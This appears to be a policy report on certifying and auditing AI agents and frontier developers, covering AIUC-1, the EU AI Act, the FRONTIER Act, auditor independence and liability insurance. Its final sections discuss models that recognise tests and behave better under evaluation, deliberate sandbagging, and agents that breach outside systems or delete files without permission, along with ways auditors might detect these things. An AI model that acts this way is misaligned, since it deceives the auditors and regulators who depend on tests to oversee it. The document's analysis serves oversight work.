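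In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The danger is that the agent pays a refund it shouldn't. The company that runs it limits which payment tools the agent can use and how much it can pay, and keeps a record of every time it uses them. Testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

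Schellman, the first approved auditor, describes the usual process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC's staff look for gaps in the customer's safeguards and help to fix them. AIUC then attacks the agent with hostile prompts, and an outside auditor decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* adds that the auditor's report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

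AIUC-1's main advantage over the other two schemes is its testing. Outside testers must check at least every three months for harmful answers, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. Auditors also examine the code, settings and logs of the working system, according to Sensiba.

None of the requirements in the July 2026 edition sets a maximum failure rate. They call for safeguards and tests of those safeguards, so a buyer has to read the report to find out how often the agent failed. Some important protections are optional, including human review of high-risk answers and a way for people to intervene while the agent is working. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the company may "implement or document" its guardrails.

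In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which system to certify and which tools and data the audit will cover. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC approves the auditors itself, whereas independent accreditors approve the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

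Zeltser is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC also helps companies fix gaps, which adds to the problem because its testers may then be judging their colleagues' advice. UL's early engineers also suggested improvements to products they were testing, but a separate council reviewed their findings.

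AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused losses. This argument is good only if AIUC, rather than another insurer, pays a large part of the claims. The fire insurers who founded UL bore their own losses and had decades of claims to learn from, while insurers of AI agents have very few claims so far.

AIUC is fairly open about these limits. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, that a certificate should never replace a bank's own judgement, and that relying on a few assessors could become "a source of correlated false confidence". If most banks relied on AIUC's tests, they could all miss the same fault.

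### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require assessment of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or policing, and others because they are safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

For most of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, the company that provides the system assesses it and signs the declaration itself, so the system can go on sale with a CE mark without an outside review. The company has to show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, kept records, provided for human oversight and made the system accurate and secure.

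Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only listed use that can require assessment by a notified body. Even then, the provider can assess its own system if it fully follows harmonised standards. The original Act, adopted by the European Union (2024), lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

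AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added. The European Union's July 2026 amendment clarifies that adding AI doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. But a manufacturer that may assess its own product by following harmonised standards can now do so only if it also follows harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, it will need a notified body.

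These standards are late. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union blamed delays in the standards, the official guidance and the appointment of national authorities. So in late 2026, companies do not yet have to carry out these assessments.

The extra time should also help notified bodies. Those that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in them, if their independence and competence have been checked. They must still apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If a system needs outside assessment and the Commission's AI Office supervises it, the Commission will be responsible for the assessment.

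### When the product changes after the test

A certificate describes a product as it was when it was assessed. This is a minor problem for an extension cord, whose maker may keep the same design for years. But an AI company may change its product every week, and even a small change to a model can alter its behaviour unexpectedly.

Suppose an assessor tests a refund agent by making 3,000 attempts to obtain an improper refund, and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 will succeed. The agent gets its certificate, and the company then switches it to a newer model that is better at most tasks but grants 1 in every 100 improper requests.

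If customers make 200 improper requests a day, the agent now pays two bad refunds a day, up from at most about one every five days. The certificate is still on the company's website, but the evidence behind it concerns a model the company no longer uses.

The table shows the average number of bad refunds the agent would pay before somebody discovered the problem. These averages hold if the switch is equally likely to happen on any day between two scheduled tests, and if those tests detect the fault.

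| Safeguard | Average number of bad refunds before discovery |
|---|---|
| A test once a year | About 365 |
| A test every three months | About 90 |
| Staff check a random 5 per cent of refunds | About 20 |
| A test before each new version goes into use | None if the test detects the fault |

Testing each version before release gives the best protection, and it needn't be expensive. If the new model grants 1 in 100 improper requests, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 26 per cent. To show again that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, as in the original test.

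UL's contract ties the certificate to a specific version of the product. The customer must tell UL about every change, and UL decides whether to assess the product again. If the customer doesn't report a change, the certificate is no longer valid. This rule is strict, but a company that updates its product weekly would have to report about 156 changes over the three years. It might delay a useful security fix to avoid the paperwork, or stop reporting small changes. UL's inspectors can spot an unreported change to an extension cord on the production line, but a yearly check of software documents could easily miss an unreported change to the software.

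The company may not know about every change, because many agents run on a model that another company supplies and updates. AIUC therefore advised the Financial Stability Board that a new assessment should follow a change to the agent's model, model version, supplier, instructions, tools, permissions or safety settings. AIUC-1's own requirements are looser. The company must test important changes before release, but it decides which changes need formal approval and does the testing itself. Outside testers may not see the new version for up to three months.

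When only part of a system has changed, AIUC prefers to reassess just that part, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is reasonable when the change is a lower refund limit, which conventional software can enforce. But a new model should probably get the full test, because retraining can change how the agent responds to almost any request.

Monitoring can find problems that testing before release missed, including tricks that customers invent later. It works well for refunds because they are frequent, easy to check and usually recoverable. AIUC recommends keeping records of what the agent did and which tools it used, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the steps it took. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be disastrous, such as an agent deleting a hospital's records, because it would find the fault only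 after the harm was done.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. If the system keeps learning, however, the provider can describe planned changes in advance and have the first assessment cover them. This would let a company retrain a system every month without a new assessment each time. The approach depends on the company setting meaningful limits, such as the highest error rate it will accept after retraining, because a vague plan could cover almost anything.

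If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the Act's new rules apply, it can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it could also discourage them from redesigning an old model or replacing it with a safer one.

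## Independent audits of frontier AI developers

An AI model can do harm before it becomes a product that anyone could certify. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new cases that month of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Developers also use models internally, sometimes without ever releasing them. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the public version's safeguards.

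Several laws and proposals therefore call for outside audits of the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed proposal for independent experts to check developers' claims about safety and security using confidential information. The paper has more than 40 authors, including people from AIUC, UL Solutions and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. These organisations could gain work if audits became standard, but the paper openly acknowledges that a cheap audit would miss a lot.

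### Why auditors need to see the whole company

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a false impression of the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- A developer runs many models at once. Auditors might examine the well-behaved public one and never see an internal version with wider permissions.
- The software around a model can change after the audit, for example when the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
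- Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as one step in a long automated task.
- A company may protect its public service well but leave its weights or training systems exposed. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers.

An audit of the whole company would cover its models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions. Training a large model takes a lot of computing, so the auditor can compare hardware use with the projects the developer has declared. If the developer's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in three months but its declared projects account for only 80 million, the auditor can ask how the other 20 million were used. Interviews with staff can show whether the company follows its own rules on releasing models or routinely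 finds ways around them.

The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harm that arises from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They exclude wider effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. This limit is sensible because an auditor can't hold one company responsible for a change in the whole economy.

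### Letting auditors see secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders. A leaked file could help a competitor, and details of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries use, such as reading documents on the company's premises or limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team. Software can also let auditors test a model without copying it or revealing the tests to the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

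Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the developer. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and the model may then pass without being any safer. The paper proposes that developers promise not to look at, keep or train on the tests. Auditors could also put distinctive text in the tests, which would help them detect later whether a model had been trained on them.

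### Four levels of assurance

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are its authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditors see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system, including versions with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and deliberate concealment |
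| 2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, samples of logs, records of decisions, and interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model and process, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, or compromised hardware |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

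The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits. It forecast that level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. Level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with large investments.

The two cheaper levels mainly catch carelessness. Their auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving them, which proved wrong at the implant maker PIP. A level 2 audit would still be a real improvement on present practice, in which most outside testers see little more than an ordinary user does.

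Qualified people are probably scarcer than money. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes.

### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, no federal law yet requires these audits. The main proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

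One of the bill's two kinds of outside check is a yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The audit would be required for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but could not make the payment depend on the result.

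A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including those for models used only inside the company. Two level 2 audits a year, at about $1 million each, would cost $6 million over three years, or 0.06 per cent of the $10 billion spending threshold.

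The IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, which would make it harder for the developer to get a report softened before officials see it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop developing or using the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

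The bill also deals with two problems that left OSHA's power press rule without any validators. Laboratories feared lawsuits under that rule, so the bill would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. A shortage of IVOs wouldn't stop developers from working, because the duty to hire one wouldn't start until the department had licensed an IVO with room for a client. But if no suitable organisation applied, the largest developers would never face this assessment. The immunity also means that a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence and reputation.

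Congress has moved slowly on AI bills. In late August, a House member was still pressing for a committee to work on the FRONTIER Act in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

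Some states have gone further. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes Connecticut's and California's measures. This table compares them with the federal bill:

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What a good result earns |
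|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Bill in Congress | The developer | Evidence that the developer followed its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Bill in Congress | The developer, from licensed IVOs | No call for corrective action |
| Connecticut's pilot | Law; the state may approve up to five IVOs | Normally the company | Help in court, but not full protection |
| California's SB 813 | Failed | Normally the developer | A shield from injury and damage claims |
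| Illinois's law | Law; audits start in 2028 | Presumably the developer, which has the duty to be audited | Compliance with that duty |

Developers will push harder to pass when the reward for certification is larger. SB 813 offered the largest reward, so it would have given developers the strongest reason to look for a lenient examiner. Connecticut's smaller reward still leaves a certified company some reason to go beyond what the certificate requires.

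Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

### The case for competing verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy analyst Dean Ball both favour licensed private verifiers. According to Weil, the case for such verifiers assumes that governments understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules can't keep up with it. OSHA's press rule, most of which still dates from 1971, makes the second assumption plausible.

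The next premise is that private verifiers are closer to the technology and will compete to design better tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks they would compete on leniency instead. A developer that can choose among IVOs will prefer a lenient one, which gives an IVO that wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. Weil compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, as Zeltser did with AIUC.

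Weil is probably right about the direction of the pressure. Boeing's representatives were expert and close to the technology, but they depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. AI evaluators can face similar pressure even when they take no fee, because a developer can refuse to show them its next model. But a developer that wants to reassure governments or large customers might pay more for a strict auditor, as makers of electrical goods did for UL's label. This works only if those customers can tell a strict audit from a lenient one.

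Supporters of the IVO model reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Weil objects that a government able to police verifiers this well would hardly need them.

A government needs far fewer experts to repeat a sample of audits than to do all of them, and officials can check whether a verifier ran the tests it promised even if they couldn't design those tests. But the government would still need enough good staff to do this, and the FAA had only 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing.

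### Does UL's history support Weil?

Supporters of private verification often point to UL, which stayed trusted even though manufacturers paid for its tests. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money if its tests were wrong. Manufacturers' fees did little harm later, Weil adds, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want rigorous tests. A rogue AI model, however, might attack a company that had never bought it, so customers would have less reason to demand safety.

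The first part of this explanation is mostly right, although manufacturers were already covering roughly the cost of UL's work by 1912. Because insurers still had to pay fire claims, they kept demanding the label after they stopped funding the tests.

The argument about buyers is weaker. Shoppers bought many irons and woodstoves without the mark, and insurers, building inspectors and retailers did more than shoppers to make the mark necessary. Fires also spread to neighbours who had not bought the product.

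Weil's account also leaves out UL's near-monopoly. Where laboratories competed, as with woodstoves, some were much less strict than others. UL's history therefore supports Weil's warning about shopping for leniency better than it supports the explanation based on buyers. It also shows why insurance might have to be compulsory, since UL's aircraft register listed only 44 aircraft when owners could legally fly uninsured.

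### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and leave verification to the insurers. Like the fire insurers behind UL, these insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. An insurer could hire an IVO to do the technical work, and could refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to decide which models were safe.

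Weil's model is car insurance. Most American states require it, and insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they protect people. But insurers were slow to produce a good testing body, even with money at stake. The institute dates from 1959, 32 years after Massachusetts became the first state to make liability insurance compulsory. Other states took longer to follow, which may explain part of the delay.

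Compulsory insurance also works poorly for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer's practices create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so the premium would reflect a thousandth of the expected harm. A higher limit would help, but no insurer could pay the full $1 trillion.

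Weil accepts this and proposes other measures for such cases. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe, all of them could have to pay a share of the damages, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Courts could award extra damages for near misses. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Better containment during tests, for example, could stop an agent from breaking into a website or escaping its developer's control. This is a good argument for containment and security, but it is weaker for a danger such as help with biological weapons, which may not cause smaller losses before a catastrophe. An insurer would then have no claims to learn from and little reason to pay for better tests.

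### Insurers are pulling back from AI

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. One proposed exclusion covers any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. Most of these policies cover businesses that use AI rather than its developers.

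Developers also have trouble finding enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright case.

Part of the problem is a lack of data. CSIS's examples of losses from false or misleading AI output and similar failures range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to that $1.5 billion settlement, so an insurer can't say what a typical claim costs. Insurers also normally rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year, and they worry that a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once.

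Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors, by charging more when they were unsure. But according to CSIS, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the operators could pay until the government agreed in 1957 to back them. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their customers' security.

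A legal requirement would increase demand for AI insurance, but it wouldn't by itself create more insurers able to pay claims. If the required cover were set too high, no developer could buy it, and the requirement would amount to a ban, even though nobody had voted for one. A government could start with an amount of cover that insurers already sell and raise it as the insurers gained experience.

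CSIS recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) partly because insurers can't see how their customers use AI. Insurers may therefore need verifiers, who in turn need someone with money at stake. The two models could be combined by requiring developers to buy insurance and letting insurers choose the IVO.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Researchers have tested another way to stop companies from choosing their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

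About half of the factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

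This is the best evidence on the payment question, because factories were chosen at random to get the new system. It shows that honest auditing can change what companies do as well as what they report. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random, from the repeat measurements, or from the new pay.

The same system would be harder to run for AI because there are few frontier developers and few specialists, and an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on computer security. A public body could still assign the lead auditor from a short approved list and pay from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues, who include Ball and Weil, mention levies, regulators' funds and payment by insurers as options, but don't recommend any of them without more research.

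The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their IVO, but the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. If officials did this often and unpredictably, it could have some of the effect of the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

### No agreed measure of dangerous behaviour

In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit. Microwave ovens have a leakage limit and chainsaws have a maximum kickback angle, but AI has no equivalent. The FRONTIER Act would require a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it gives no method for measuring either. Each IVO would propose its own tests when it applied for a licence, so two IVOs could honestly reach different conclusions about the same developer. This would make it harder to prove that an IVO had been lenient.

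Even an apparently simple measure can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 995 out of 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the model is safe enough depends on how many attempts the developer allows, how quickly the developer notices them, and how much damage one answer could do.

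The result also depends on the tester's skill. If auditors fail to get dangerous help from a model in three weeks, the model may be unable to give it, or the auditors may not have found the right way to ask. Brundage and colleagues note that some published tests are of poor quality or have leaked into training data, and that others may not measure what they are meant to. Tests will probably improve, but regulators can't easily set the pass mark, because the worst AI catastrophes haven't happened and so can't be studied as road accidents can.

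### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a microwave oven leaks the same amount of radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, the subject of a scandal in 2015, also behaved differently under test, because engineers had deliberately written software that cut emissions during official tests. But an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

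In recent system cards, the reports published with new models, developers say that models sometimes show signs of knowing they are being evaluated, and that newer models in some cases show more of these signs than older ones. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the models are hiding anything, since a model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway.

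A model's ability to recognise tests could make an audit much less likely to detect misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Auditors would then see misbehaviour in 0.1 per cent of tests. In 300 independent tests, they would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be 5 per cent.

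A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind won't necessarily reveal it. Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary work, or examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. They can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, although it isn't always reliable. These methods require more access than a customer gets.

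Auditors who examine the whole company can also compare test results with records of how the model behaved in real use. If a model never deletes files without permission in tests but does so once a week when the developer's own staff use it, the tests are missing a real failure. These comparisons work best for frequent, minor failures. The records may contain no earlier examples of the rare catastrophes that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent.
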